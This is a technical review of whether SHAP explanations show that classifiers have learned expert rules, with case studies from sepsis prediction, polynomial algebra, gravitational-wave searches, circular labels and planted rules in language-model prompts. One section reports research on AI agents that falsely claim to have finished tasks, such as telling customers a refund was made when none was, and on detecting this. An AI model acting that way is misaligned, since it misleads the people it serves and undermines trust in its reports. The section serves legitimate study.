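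Several of the features with the highest SHAP values also appear in clinical risk scores. They include urea, platelet count, blood pressure and the Glasgow coma score, a measure of consciousness. Glucose and lipase, a digestive enzyme, also ranked high, although doctors less often associate them with death from sepsis. (The paper also puts the Glasgow coma score in this second group, which must be a slip, since it is part of SOFA.) Lipase may rank high because doctors order the test only for some patients, and XGBoost can use the fact that a result is missing.

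Van Doorn and colleagues compare the model's top 20 features with the criteria in abbMEDS, mREMS and two sets of criteria for recognising sepsis in a supplementary table, and report that most of the criteria are among the 20. This is a generous standard for a match, because a list of 20 can include most of what an emergency department routinely measures.

The verdicts were much less alike:

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
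|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.852 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SOFA | 0.752 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Doctors (average) | 0.735 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| abbMEDS | 0.631 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| mREMS | 0.630 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

If XGBoost had reproduced abbMEDS or mREMS, it would have had the same AUC as that score. Its AUC was more than 0.2 higher than either score's, so it must have ranked many patients differently despite the shared features. The study does not show where the advantage came from. It might come from glucose, lipase and other tests that the scores leave out, or from better use of the shared features. Training XGBoost on only the variables in one score would have separated the two explanations.

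The size of the advantage is uncertain because only 13 of the 100 comparison patients died. The model identified 12 of them and SOFA identified 10, a difference too small to support the paper's reported p-value of 0.003. The model identified four or five more deaths than the two weaker scores did. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they worked from reconstructed records and could not see the patients.

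The study's entry criteria may also have affected the ranking. Every patient had to meet at least two standard criteria for sepsis, which include a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, so the patients were more alike on these measurements than emergency patients in general. This would tend to make the measurements less useful for telling the patients apart. A feature that experts rightly use to recognise sepsis could therefore rank low in a model trained only on patients who have it.

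In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026), the inputs to an XGBoost model for emergency patients included triage level, the urgency category that staff assign on arrival. The top six features by SHAP were blood oxygen, systolic blood pressure, triage level, heart rate, age and breathing rate. The paper considers this clinically plausible, since triage nurses and doctors routinely check these things. Triage level ranked third, but removing it lowered the AUC only from 0.828 to 0.817, presumably because the vital signs carry much of the same information. Its high SHAP rank therefore did not mean that the model needed it to predict well.

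### Turning a ranking into rules

In *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation*, Pickering, Del Rio Almajano and colleagues (2023) went further than either of the 2021 studies by building new rules from the top SHAP features and measuring how well those rules worked. They used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network. None of these is a boosted-tree model, so the study is evidence about SHAP rankings in general and only indirectly about XGBoost.

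The task comes from cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm that takes a set of polynomials and divides space into regions, called cells, in which no polynomial changes sign. The algorithm handles the variables one at a time. Any order gives a correct answer, but some orders take far longer than others. In the paper's two-variable example, one order produces 57 cells and the other 3. With three variables there are six possible orders, and the models learned to predict the fastest.

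Experts had already written heuristics for this choice. The Brown heuristic, from 2004, starts with the variable whose highest power in any of the polynomials is lowest, and breaks ties with two further criteria. A newer heuristic called gmods, the best available when the study began, adds up each variable's highest power in each polynomial and starts with the variable that has the lowest sum. Suppose x appears only once, as x², while y appears to the first power in each of four polynomials. The Brown heuristic starts with y, whose highest power is 1 rather than 2, while gmods starts with x, whose sum is 2 rather than 4.

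The models could use 81 features, which a program had generated by applying simple operations, such as the maximum, sum and average, to the powers of each variable. This method deliberately generalised measures that experts had picked by hand, so the 81 included the measures used in gmods and the Brown heuristic. Many of the features were also near-duplicates, and 18 were left after Pickering and colleagues merged those that would lead to the same rule. The features most important to the models were therefore likely to include some that the experts had chosen.

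They computed SHAP values on 100 test problems and combined the four models' rankings by a vote, in which a feature earned 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The measure used by gmods won with 3.333 points, so it must have come first for three models and third for the other. This is a clear feature match, but two of the paper's four authors had designed gmods, so the comparison was not blind. The average power of a variable across the terms of each polynomial, averaged again over the polynomials, came second, and no expert had treated it as important before.

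The paper also says that the features in third, eighth and tenth place describe the tools of the Brown heuristic. This is hard to reconcile with the vote. The heuristic's first criterion, a variable's highest power, came 11th of the 18, and the second, the highest total degree of any term containing the variable, came last. The paper defines the third criterion in two ways, as the number of terms that contain the variable (eighth place) and as the sum of its powers (third place). The features in third and tenth place measure powers and total degrees, but they add them up where the first two Brown criteria take the maximum. Counting them as a match ignores that difference, which is exactly what separates gmods from the first Brown criterion.

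Pickering and colleagues then made a rule from each of the top six features, and from every ordered set of three. They ran the rules on 1,019 problems from a standard collection, many of which come from real applications. They counted any problem still unfinished after 60 seconds as taking 120 seconds.

| Rule for choosing the order | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20,797 |
| Fifth-ranked feature | 10,837 |
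| Sixth-ranked feature | 8,772 |
| Fourth-ranked feature | 8,683 |
| Brown heuristic | 7,843 |
| Third-ranked feature | 7,525 |
| First-ranked feature (the same rule as gmods) | 7,192 |
| Second-ranked feature | 7,139 |
| First-ranked feature, with ties broken by the second and then the third | 6,896 |
| Fastest order for every problem | 4,822 |

These running times are much stronger evidence than the ranking that the features are useful. The ranking depends on what four models happened to learn, on how SHAP divides credit among overlapping features, and on approximations, since exact SHAP values were infeasible to compute for three of the models. A rule's running time depends on none of these, and a bad rule is easy to spot because it is slow. The rules made from the features ranked fourth, fifth and sixth were all slower than the Brown heuristic, even though that heuristic's main criterion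 ranked only 11th. A feature can change a model's output a lot when combined with other features without making a good rule by itself.

The best new rule took 296 seconds (about 4%) less than gmods. It completed about three more problems on average, which may account for most of the difference, since each could reduce the total by 60 to 120 seconds. Pickering and colleagues also chose the rule from 120 combinations using the same 1,019 problems, so it could have won by luck. That is less likely than usual here because the combination with the lowest total time was the top three features in their original order, the obvious one to try first.

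The new rule amounts to gmods with better tie-breaking, since gmods chooses at random when two variables have the same sum. It doesn't seem to matter much which feature breaks the tie. A combination that used the fourth-ranked feature instead of the second took 6,897 seconds, almost the same as the new rule. The value of the second-ranked feature is clearer when it is used alone, which was slightly faster than using gmods. A SHAP ranking had led researchers to a measure that experts had overlooked and that worked about as well as their best one.

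The experiment does not show whether SHAP was needed to find these features, because it includes no rules based on another kind of ranking. *Differential Proteomics to Symbolic Rules* (2026) makes that comparison, using rules derived from protein measurements in lung-cancer patients and guided by SHAP values from a linear model. In the main analysis of 111 patients, the SHAP-guided rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.957. Rules guided by the size of the model's coefficients scored the same, and rules made without SHAP scored 0.991. In a second analysis of 102 patients, the rules scored 0.980 with SHAP and 0.976 without it. The SHAP filter was unlikely to make much difference, because its cut-off was zero and all 100 proteins passed it in the main analysis. Coefficient size is a natural alternative to SHAP for ranking features in a linear model,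 and gain or permutation importance could serve as the comparison for boosted trees.

The running times show that gmods is a good rule and that its measure was important to the models, but they don't show that any of the four models had learned gmods. A model could use the same sums of powers in some other way and still pick fast orders. To find out whether a model had learned the rule, one would have to compare the orders that the model and the rule choose on each problem.

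### A boosted classifier against a written rule

Malz, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0*, compared SHAP rankings for XGBoost with the experts' usual rule. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, and those detected come from collisions of black holes or neutron stars. Several search programs, called pipelines, scan the same detector data for these waves. Each pipeline assigns its candidates a false alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce something as convincing. The usual rule accepts a candidate if the lowest rate from any pipeline is below one per year.

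This is an "or" rule, since a single pipeline below the limit is enough. Malz and colleagues suspected that it wastes information, because a real signal should usually show up in several pipelines, while a burst of noise may trigger only one. They trained XGBoost on replayed detector data into which other researchers had inserted artificial signals, so they knew which 5,910 of the 9,948 candidates were signals.

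The SHAP results agreed with the astronomers' rule. The most important features were the false alarm rates from the pipelines that search for known waveforms, with PyCBC's ranked first. Lower false alarm rates pushed the prediction towards "signal", as the rule would suggest. The strength of the signal relative to the noise came next, and the estimated mass of the colliding objects mattered less. From these results alone, a reader could easily have concluded that XGBoost had rediscovered the rule.

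XGBoost's classifications of real candidates suggest that it did not learn the experts' rule. Only one pipeline, GstLAL, found a candidate from June 2023, and gave it a low false alarm rate. The candidate passes the rule, but XGBoost gave it a confidence of 0.35, below the cut-off of 0.5. Later checks found signs that it came from the instruments. Another candidate, from March 2020, had a false alarm rate of 1.3 per year in two pipelines, so it narrowly fails the rule, but XGBoost gave it 0.82. If it is real, it is the third collision of two neutron stars that gravitational-wave detectors have recorded. Malz and colleagues found that in most cases where XGBoost and the rule disagreed, XGBoost had either rejected a candidate that lacked support from several pipelines or accepted a weak one that three or four had found.

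In terms of the payment example, experts had written "A or B" and the model had moved some way towards "A and B", with the same features at the top of the list. The difference was almost invisible in the first test, on held-out candidates from the training dataset. XGBoost found 310 of 591 signals with no false alarms, and the rule found 302 with one. It became obvious on a second set of artificial signals, from a later observing run:

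| Method | Signals found (of 533) | False alarms (of 670 noise events) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 305 | 51 |
| XGBoost | 287 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 316 | 15 |
| Neural network | 334 | 18 |

XGBoost nearly eliminated the false alarms but missed 18 more signals than the rule did. Malz and colleagues accept this because a false discovery is worse for astronomers than a missed one, though they warn that the model's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances when the data change. Both artificial datasets contain far more signals than the real sky, so the counts are useful for comparing the methods but not for predicting how often each would be right.

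The table also shows that models with similar top features can reach different verdicts. False alarm rates dominated the SHAP rankings of XGBoost, logistic regression and the neural network, but the number of false alarms they raised ranged from 4 to 18, and the number of signals they found ranged from 287 to 334. Logistic regression can only add up the evidence from the pipelines, so strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from another. XGBoost could do the same or require several pipelines to agree, and the study's SHAP summary plots cannot show which it does.

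## What if the heuristic also supplied the labels?

The labels in those four comparisons recorded facts, but often no such record exists. A bank may know which payments its rule flagged but not which ones were fraudulent, and train its model on the flags. The flags are then a **circular label**, one derived from the same variables that the model receives as inputs.

When the rule supplies the labels, a good classifier has to reproduce the rule. It has to match the rule on the flagged payments as well as overall, because if the rule flags 2% of payments, a model that never flags anything still agrees with it 98% of the time. Amount and account age will then top the SHAP list whether the rule catches most frauds or none. Since the match is equally likely either way, by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the probability that the rule is any good. If only one flagged payment in ten is really a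 fraud, the model will repeat the other nine false alarms.

Even then, the model is certain to recover the rule only for payments like those in the training data. If hardly any training payments lie between $900 and $1,100, the model can place its threshold anywhere in that range. If every new account in the data also has fewer than five past payments, the model can use the number of payments instead of the account's age. The mistake will appear only when a new customer makes many payments in the first week.

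A heuristic can enter the training data in three ways:

- **The rule defines the label.** A program applies the rule to the inputs and stores the result as the label, as with the bank's flags. A feature match is almost certain and reveals nothing about fraud.
- **Experts who use the rule assign the label.** Investigators decide which payments were fraudulent, but they look out for large payments from new accounts, or review only the payments that the rule flagged. The model learns this habit along with anything else they noticed, so a match is partly circular.
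- **The rule's output is an input.** The labels are confirmed frauds, but one column holds the rule's verdict. The model can use that column without working out the rule for itself. Amount and account age might then rank low even though the model follows the rule closely.

### A water-quality label that depended on the air

In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their own water-monitoring dataset. Four columns came from a small sensor station, which measured dissolved solids in a container of water and the temperature, humidity and gas resistance of the air above it. Four more held artificial signals for chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) at two points in a simulated water network. A threshold rule over these eight columns labelled each row "Very Good", "Good" or "Poor". The models received the same eight columns plus 20 altered copies of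 the four sensor columns, so all 28 inputs either helped define the label or were copies of columns that did.

The two tree-based models scored almost perfectly. A random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.994, and XGBoost had 0.991. Logistic regression had only 0.799. Neji and colleagues explain that trees can copy a threshold rule almost exactly because they also split on thresholds, while logistic regression can't represent a sudden step. The scores therefore measured how well each kind of model could express the rule.

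They then computed path-dependent SHAP values for a random forest, though not for XGBoost, and added up the importance of each column and its copies:

| Column, with its copies | Share of total SHAP importance |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | 50.1% |
| Dissolved solids | 33.0% |
| Gas resistance of the air | 9.4% |
| Air humidity | 7.2% |
| Chlorine and turbidity (four columns) | 0.3% |

The model's only inputs were the columns that define the label and copies of those columns, so together they were bound to receive all the importance. The sensor columns and their copies account for 99.7% of it, which Neji and colleagues present as a sign that the model was reconstructing the label. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining 0.3% also belongs to label-defining columns.

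The more useful finding is that about 67% of the importance went to properties of the air. If a model meant to classify water depends mainly on air temperature, its labels are probably faulty, and the near-perfect scores did not reveal this. SHAP exposed the problem because the researchers compared the ranking with what the columns measure. Comparing it only with the labelling rule would have shown a match and might have reassured them.

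The exact shares depend on the copies. When Neji and colleagues removed all 20 copies, retrained, and used interventional SHAP, the chlorine and turbidity columns together received at least 15% of the importance. Some of that change may come from the different value function. Removing the copies lowered the random forest's score only from 0.996 to 0.987, because the eight original columns still defined the label.

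Splitting the data by time lowered the score far more. On the current version of the data, a random forest scored 0.976 on randomly chosen test rows, but 0.341 when the researchers trained it on earlier readings and tested it on later ones. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split puts a near-duplicate of almost every test row in the training set. The old labelling rule also covered the later readings, so a model that had recovered its thresholds should have kept most of its score. So even with a circular label, a high score on randomly chosen rows can overstate how much of the rule a model has learned.

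Neji and colleagues also rebuilt the label, using six properties of the water and fixed thresholds from drinking-water standards. All 20,795 rows with the necessary data came out as "Very Good", although 72% of them were "Poor" under the old label. Since a label that never varies is useless for training, they switched to detecting simulated cyberattacks, where the label is based on what the attack program did. No model did better on this task than always predicting "normal", and XGBoost predicted "normal" for every test case. They did not report SHAP values for the new task.

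### A test for circular labels

Neji and colleagues could audit their labels because they knew the rule behind them, but people who download a dataset often don't know the rule. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) propose a test that can reveal a circular label without knowing the rule. They were particularly concerned about sepsis. In a review of sepsis prediction, 21 of 22 studies took their labels from an official definition of the condition, and the datasets also contained the measurements that the definition uses.

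Their test relies on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. It has two steps:

1. **Find the simplest near-perfect fit.** Fit an additive model to every possible combination of features, and calculate how much of the variation in the label each one explains. The measure is D² = 1 − D/D₀, where D is the model's misfit and D₀ is the misfit of a constant prediction. Choose the combination with the highest D², which must be close to 1. If several tie, choose the one with the fewest adjustable parameters.
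2. **Check that the other features drop out.** Fit a model with all the features. If the curves for the features outside the chosen combination are flat at zero, the chosen features are circular. Hagmann and Riezler call this flattening nullification.

The second step separates features that define the label from features that are only correlated with it. A correlated feature helps the model only when the defining feature is missing. Hagmann and Riezler prove that the step works with enough data, if an additive model can approximate the rule.

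One example is the liver part of SOFA, a score for the severity of organ failure. It depends only on bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, and rises from 0 to 4 as bilirubin passes 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9. In data from 620 intensive-care patients, a model using bilirubin alone had a D² of 100%, and its curve rose in steps that matched the definition. Without bilirubin, four other measurements explained 26% of the variation. When the model also included bilirubin, the curves for those four measurements went flat.

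A second example concerns searches for earlier patents relevant to a new one. The labels ranked each earlier patent by its connection to the new one: 0 for no citation, 1 for a citation by the inventor, 2 for a citation by a patent examiner, and 3 for a patent on the same invention. Three columns that recorded these connections explained 100% of the variation in the labels. Two measures of text similarity explained 62% by themselves but added nothing once the model had the other three columns. A feature can therefore predict a label quite well without being part of its definition.

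The test gives less clear results for rules that are not simple sums. The kidney part of SOFA takes the worse of two scores, one for creatinine (another waste product) and one for urine output. The two measurements together reached 95%, compared with 25% for the other features. Hagmann and Riezler attribute the imperfect creatinine curve to a shortage of patients with high creatinine but normal urine output.

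The payment rule has the same difficulty. In the earlier simple case, where the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the label's variance is 3/16. The main effects of amount and account age contribute 1/16 each, and their joint effect contributes the other 1/16. A plain sum of two curves therefore reaches a D² of only 2/3, even though the two features fully determine the label. The test can still succeed if it includes a joint curve for the pair, which Hagmann and Riezler's definition allows, or if it adds the curves in log-odds. On that scale, each condition can contribute too little to flag a payment by itself but enough when both hold.

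The same procedure also works on a trained model, with the model's predictions in place of the labels. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network that predicted the liver score from 45 measurements and was right 98.1% of the time. Additive models that included bilirubin explained 99% of the variation in the network's predictions. Four other measurements explained 70% without bilirubin, but their curves went flat when bilirubin was included, so the network had evidently learned the bilirubin rule and little else.

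They also checked that the test does not detect circularity where there is none. A network trained on the patent data with the citation columns had a perfect F1 score, which fell to 0% when they set those columns to zero. Another network, trained without the columns, scored 75.9%. The test showed that the first network relied only on the citations and that the second relied on the similarity of the texts.

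This test can reveal a rule's thresholds because it draws the curves. It needs only a model's predictions, so it should also work for XGBoost, although Hagmann and Riezler tried it on neural networks. Its main practical weakness is the number of feature combinations. With 45 features there are about 35 trillion, so Hagmann and Riezler tested only the five features most strongly correlated with the network's output. That selection might leave out a feature that matters in a few rare cases.

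### When experts assign the labels

Hagmann and Riezler suggest avoiding the problem by asking experts for their own judgement. In an earlier project they describe, doctors recorded every day whether each intensive-care patient had sepsis. The doctors knew the official definition, so their labels could still have been circular. But the agreement between their judgements and the definition had a kappa of only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a model trained on the doctors' labels, a higher platelet count also went with a higher risk of sepsis, which contradicts the definition.

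Whenever experts assign the labels, it is easy to check how often those labels agree with the rule. If investigators' verdicts almost always agree with the payment rule, a feature match means little more than it would if the labels were the rule's own flags. Weak agreement leaves more for the model to learn beyond the rule, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, since careless labelling would also lower agreement.

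### False success in AI agents

A label can also be only partly circular. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. A false success occurs when an agent reports finishing a task it hasn't finished, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark, of which 1,730 ended in failure according to the database.

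The database didn't record whether the agent had admitted the failure, so Advani searched each failed conversation's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" and "has been" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" and a transfer to a human counted as admissions. Advani labelled the 616 messages with a claim and no admission as false successes. Human judgement agreed with these labels in 91.5% of the 200 failed conversations checked.

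Advani then trained XGBoost to distinguish the false successes from the 8,146 real ones by the words and two-word phrases in the closing messages, the same text that had supplied the labels. The model had an AUC of 0.940. Its most important features included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", which come from the search phrases. Advani measured importance by gain, not SHAP, and the two can disagree, as the fever-and-cough example showed. Still, a reader could reasonably suspect that the model had only learned to reproduce the search.

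That can't be the whole explanation, because the database alone identified the real successes, and an agent that has really issued a refund may also write "has been". If a share q of the real successes passed the phrase search, the search by itself would have an AUC of 1 − q/2, since every false success passes it and ties count as half. That would match the detector's 0.940 if q were 12%, but would be only 0.60 if q were 80%. Comparing the detector with this baseline would directly measure how much the labelling phrases could contribute.

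Advani instead removed 30 features and retrained the detector, and the AUC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. This shows that the detector can do without those features, but it doesn't rule out that the detector was still picking up the search phrases, for three reasons:

- **It is unclear which features were removed.** The main text describes them as the top 30 trigger words from the search, while the appendix describes them as the 30 most important features. These are different sets. The appendix's list includes "let me" and "you for", which are not search phrases.
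- **Parts of the phrases probably remained.** The appendix's list contains "has been" and "been processed" but not the single words "has" and "been", or pairs such as "been updated". XGBoost could have used these instead.
- **The detector may have recognised the tasks.** The random split allowed the same customer request to appear in both training and test data, handled by different agents. For requests that were not in the training data, the AUC was only 0.825. A detector that remembers which requests usually go wrong doesn't need the phrases as much.

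Another of Advani's checks is more convincing. A detector trained on everything except the closing message had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. A detector can therefore perform almost as well without the text that supplied the labels, although agents may make similar claims earlier in a conversation.

Advani also repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and separate tests check what they did. The labels came from that record and the tests, while the detector's only input was the sequence of requests the agent sent to the apps. The labels and features had no text in common. XGBoost distinguished the 1,425 false successes from the 454 honest failures with an AUC of 0.953 on new tasks.

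This is good evidence that false success is real and detectable without the search phrases. But the second detector had a different and perhaps easier job, because it only had to tell false successes from failures the agent had admitted, not from real successes. Its high score therefore can't show what the customer-service detector had learned.

### When a clinical score is also an input

Hospital studies often give the model a score that overlaps with the outcome. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients*, trained XGBoost on patients who had surgery to remove a blood clot from inside the skull. They defined sepsis as an infection plus a rise of at least two points in SOFA. The patient's first SOFA score was also one of the 13 inputs, and it ranked first by mean absolute SHAP.

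The overlap is partial, because the label depends on a later rise in the score and on an infection. If the inputs had defined the label completely, XGBoost should have been almost perfect, but its AUC was 0.794. By contrast, the label in the Maastricht sepsis study was death, which SOFA does not define.

Yu and colleagues removed SOFA and retrained the model. The results were:

| Patients | AUC with SOFA | AUC without SOFA | p-value |
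|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | 0.794 | 0.757 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-III (same hospital, mostly earlier years) | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.458 |
| eICU (many US hospitals) | 0.837 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| Hospital in Jiangsu, China | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.081 |

They conclude that the model's performance in other groups of patients did not depend solely on SOFA. That is fair, but the top feature in the new model was the Glasgow coma score, which is itself a component of SOFA. The model also still had data on which patients were receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure, another sign of a failing organ. Removing a score but keeping its components lets the model rebuild part of it, so the small drop in AUC could mean either that the score was unimportant or that the model got the same information from other features.

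*Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* also changes the outcome. The model's inputs included triage level, and its outcome included intensive care, ventilation, resuscitation, death and escalation to certain emergency treatments. Staff may be quicker to give those treatments to patients with an urgent triage level, so the expert judgement in the input could also have influenced the label.

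Besides removing triage level, as described earlier, the researchers therefore narrowed the outcome by leaving out escalation, and then made both changes together:

| Version of the XGBoost model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.828 | 0.774–0.882 |
| Without triage level | 0.817 | 0.760–0.874 |
| Narrower outcome | 0.812 | 0.750–0.874 |
| Both changes | 0.801 | 0.735–0.867 |

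The model clearly did more than repeat the triage decision, which had an AUC of only 0.746 by itself. It is harder to say how much the overlap contributed. The test group had only 64 patients with the original outcome and 53 with the narrower one, so the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The researchers had also already examined this group in an earlier analysis.

Neither change fully removes the problem. The inputs still included the vital signs that help staff choose a triage level, and the narrower outcome still included admission to intensive care, which staff also decide. An outcome such as death alone would depend less on staff decisions, but only 31 of the study's 1,842 patients died within the three days it covered.

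## How often does SHAP find a rule that was planted?

In a hospital or a bank, nobody can look up which rule a classifier has learned. Experimenters can instead plant a rule of their own in the data or the system, apply SHAP as if they knew nothing about it, and compare the result with what they planted. This is the most direct test because it is the only one where anyone knows the right answer beforehand.

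### Where to plant the rule

The simplest place to plant a rule is in the labels. A bank could generate artificial payments, flag the large ones from new accounts, train XGBoost on the flags and look at the SHAP ranking. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) built datasets this way in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*. A formula computes each label from a few informative features. The datasets also contain redundant features, which are mixtures of the informative ones, and nuisance features, which are random numbers.

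If account age is missing from the top of the list, SHAP may have overlooked it, or XGBoost may have learned to predict the flags without it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore separate the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction, and judge explanations only by the features that influence the prediction. They measure a feature's influence by lowering it one small step and recording the change in the output. This works for their neural network, whose output changes smoothly, but would work badly for boosted trees, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Lowering a $5,000 payment by $10 usually crosses no threshold, so the amount would seem to have no influence.

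Experimenters can also plant the rule in the system itself, so it can't get lost during training. The most thorough experiment of this kind used language models rather than boosted classifiers.

### Fourteen rules in five language models

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to explain thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality. Each language model had already scored the topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive, controversial or interdisciplinary they are, and these scores were the features. The outputs were seven measurements of the explanation: its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and the language model's own ratings of biased framing, information overload and oversimplification.

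A program checked each topic's scores and added an instruction to the prompt if they met a planted condition:

| Type of rule | Condition | Instruction | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Commonality is 4 or less | Answer in one sentence (otherwise in several paragraphs) | 3 |
| Conjunction | Commonality is 2 or less and positivity is 3 or more | Write several paragraphs, with a subjective, negative tone if positivity is 4 or more | 5 |
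| Disconnected ranges | The conjunction as above, and separately: interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | As above, and separately: use convoluted language | 6 |

Each pair is a condition and an output it should affect. The conjunction has the same form as the payment rule, with "uncommon and positive" in place of "large and new". The last group is easier than its name suggests. It keeps the conjunction's instructions about length and tone, so at least two of its six pairs involve no disconnected range.

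Sovrano scored the results by **mean reciprocal rank**, which takes 1 divided by the position of the right answer in a ranked list and averages this over all the tests. Suppose somebody plants three rules in a fraud model, and a method produces a list of candidates for each. The first rule is at the top of its list, the second is in third place, and the third is missing. The scores are 1, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.44. At the strictest cut-off, only first places count, so the score is the share of tests in which the right answer came first, which is 1/3 here.

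### Which features SHAP put first

A feature in the SHAP ranking counted as correct if the planted condition used it. SHAP scored 0.42 for each GPT model and 0.33 for each Llama model when only first place counted, and between 0.51 and 0.62 when the top ten counted. A random order of 11 features would put any given feature first 9% of the time and would score about 0.27 over the top ten, so SHAP did clearly better than chance.

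The scores for first place may understate how well SHAP did. Only one feature can come first, so if each relevant feature was scored separately, even a perfect ranking would score just 0.5 on a two-feature rule. Sovrano does not specify whether features were scored this way, but SHAP scored exactly 0.40 on the conjunctions for all five language models, which suggests that the scoring method limited the score.

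The one-feature rule is easier to interpret, since commonality is the only right answer. The published scores imply the following ranks:

| Language model | SHAP rank of commonality | Correlation between commonality and length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.15 |

(The last column is distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships and runs from 0 to 1.)

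The planted rule hardly shows in the smaller Llama model's measurements, perhaps because the model often ignored the instruction or because too few topics had a commonality of 5. SHAP could not have found a pattern that the data barely contained. This does not explain the result for the larger Llama model, where the correlation was stronger than in GPT-4o but commonality still ranked fourth.

Some of the remaining failures may come from how Sovrano estimated the SHAP values. The calculation requires the output for a topic with one score changed, but nobody can make a topic more common without changing anything else about it. The program therefore found a real topic with scores close to the required ones and used its explanation instead. If that topic was also more controversial, SHAP could attribute the effect of controversy to commonality. Sovrano found that choosing between equally close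 substitutes made little difference, but this doesn't show how close they were. The program also sampled the orders of features instead of calculating them all. TreeSHAP needs neither substitutes nor sampling for a boosted classifier.

The baseline also affects how the features rank. Unknown features took values just below the lowest in the data, so SHAP compared each topic with an uncommon one of low positivity, which already meets one of the planted rule's two conditions. If the output followed the rule perfectly, an uncommon and positive topic would differ from the baseline only in positivity, so positivity would get all the credit. Commonality would get credit only for topics that are both common and positive, where it cancels the effect of positivity. Positivity would therefore rank above commonality, although the rule needs both.

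### Recovering whole rules with RuleFit and RuleSHAP

A feature ranking can't contain a rule, so Sovrano also tested methods that write rules out. The best known is RuleFit. As Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, explain, it trains many trees, turns their paths into yes-or-no rules, and combines these in a linear model:

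F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(x) + Σ bⱼxⱼ

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if the case meets rule k and 0 if it doesn't, xⱼ is the value of feature j, and the a's and b's are weights. A lasso fit sets most of the weights to zero, and the extracted rules are those with nonzero weights. A tree that splits first on the amount and then on the account's age would supply the candidate rules "over $1,000" and "over $1,000 and under 30 days old". If the second has a nonzero weight after the fit, RuleFit has recovered the payment rule.

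RuleFit builds each rule from the conditions along a tree path, starting at the root. If a tree splits on the customer's country first, every rule from that tree includes a condition on country, so the payment rule without that condition is not among the candidates. Spadaccini and colleagues avoid this by forming rules from every combination of the conditions on a path.

Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP to steer RuleFit in two places. XGBoost builds the trees, but at each level it considers only about one feature, drawn at random with a preference for features that have high SHAP values. The lasso then penalises a rule less if SHAP ranks its features highly. (Spadaccini and colleagues also call their method RuleSHAP, but theirs is a Bayesian model that uses SHAP to report effects and their uncertainty.)

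An extracted rule counted as exact if it had the planted rule's output, features and thresholds. The table gives mean reciprocal rank, counting first places only and averaging over the five language models:

| Method | One feature | Conjunction | Disconnected ranges | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
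| SHAP ranking (features only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The 14 pairs and five language models gave 70 tests. RuleSHAP put the exact rule first in 40 of them and RuleFit in 22. The SHAP row is for a much easier test, which requires a relevant feature but no threshold or logic. Single decision trees probably failed because they report only complete paths, which usually include extra conditions.

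RuleSHAP's lead suggests that the SHAP values contained information about the planted rules, because guiding the trees with a meaningless ranking should not have helped. When Sovrano removed the SHAP weights from the tree-building step, exact recoveries fell from 40 to 13. That drop may exaggerate SHAP's contribution, because if the trees still considered about one feature per level, most of their splits would have been on irrelevant features. Ordinary RuleFit recovered 22 rules exactly, more than RuleSHAP did without the weights.

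RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit also depends on the output being tested. In the 30 tests that used direct measurements such as length, RuleSHAP found 22 exact rules and RuleFit found 17. In the 40 tests that used the language models' ratings of their own writing, RuleSHAP found 18 and RuleFit found 5. Most of the improvement comes from tests using these ratings, which Sovrano treats as supplementary because they may be biased.

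The method's best result was for the length of GPT-4o's explanations. The top rule, "commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more", matched the planted rule exactly and had 18 times the weight of the next rule. The five-point scores made this easier than it would be with payments, because each feature has only four possible thresholds. A dollar amount has thousands, and many of them may fit the training data equally well.

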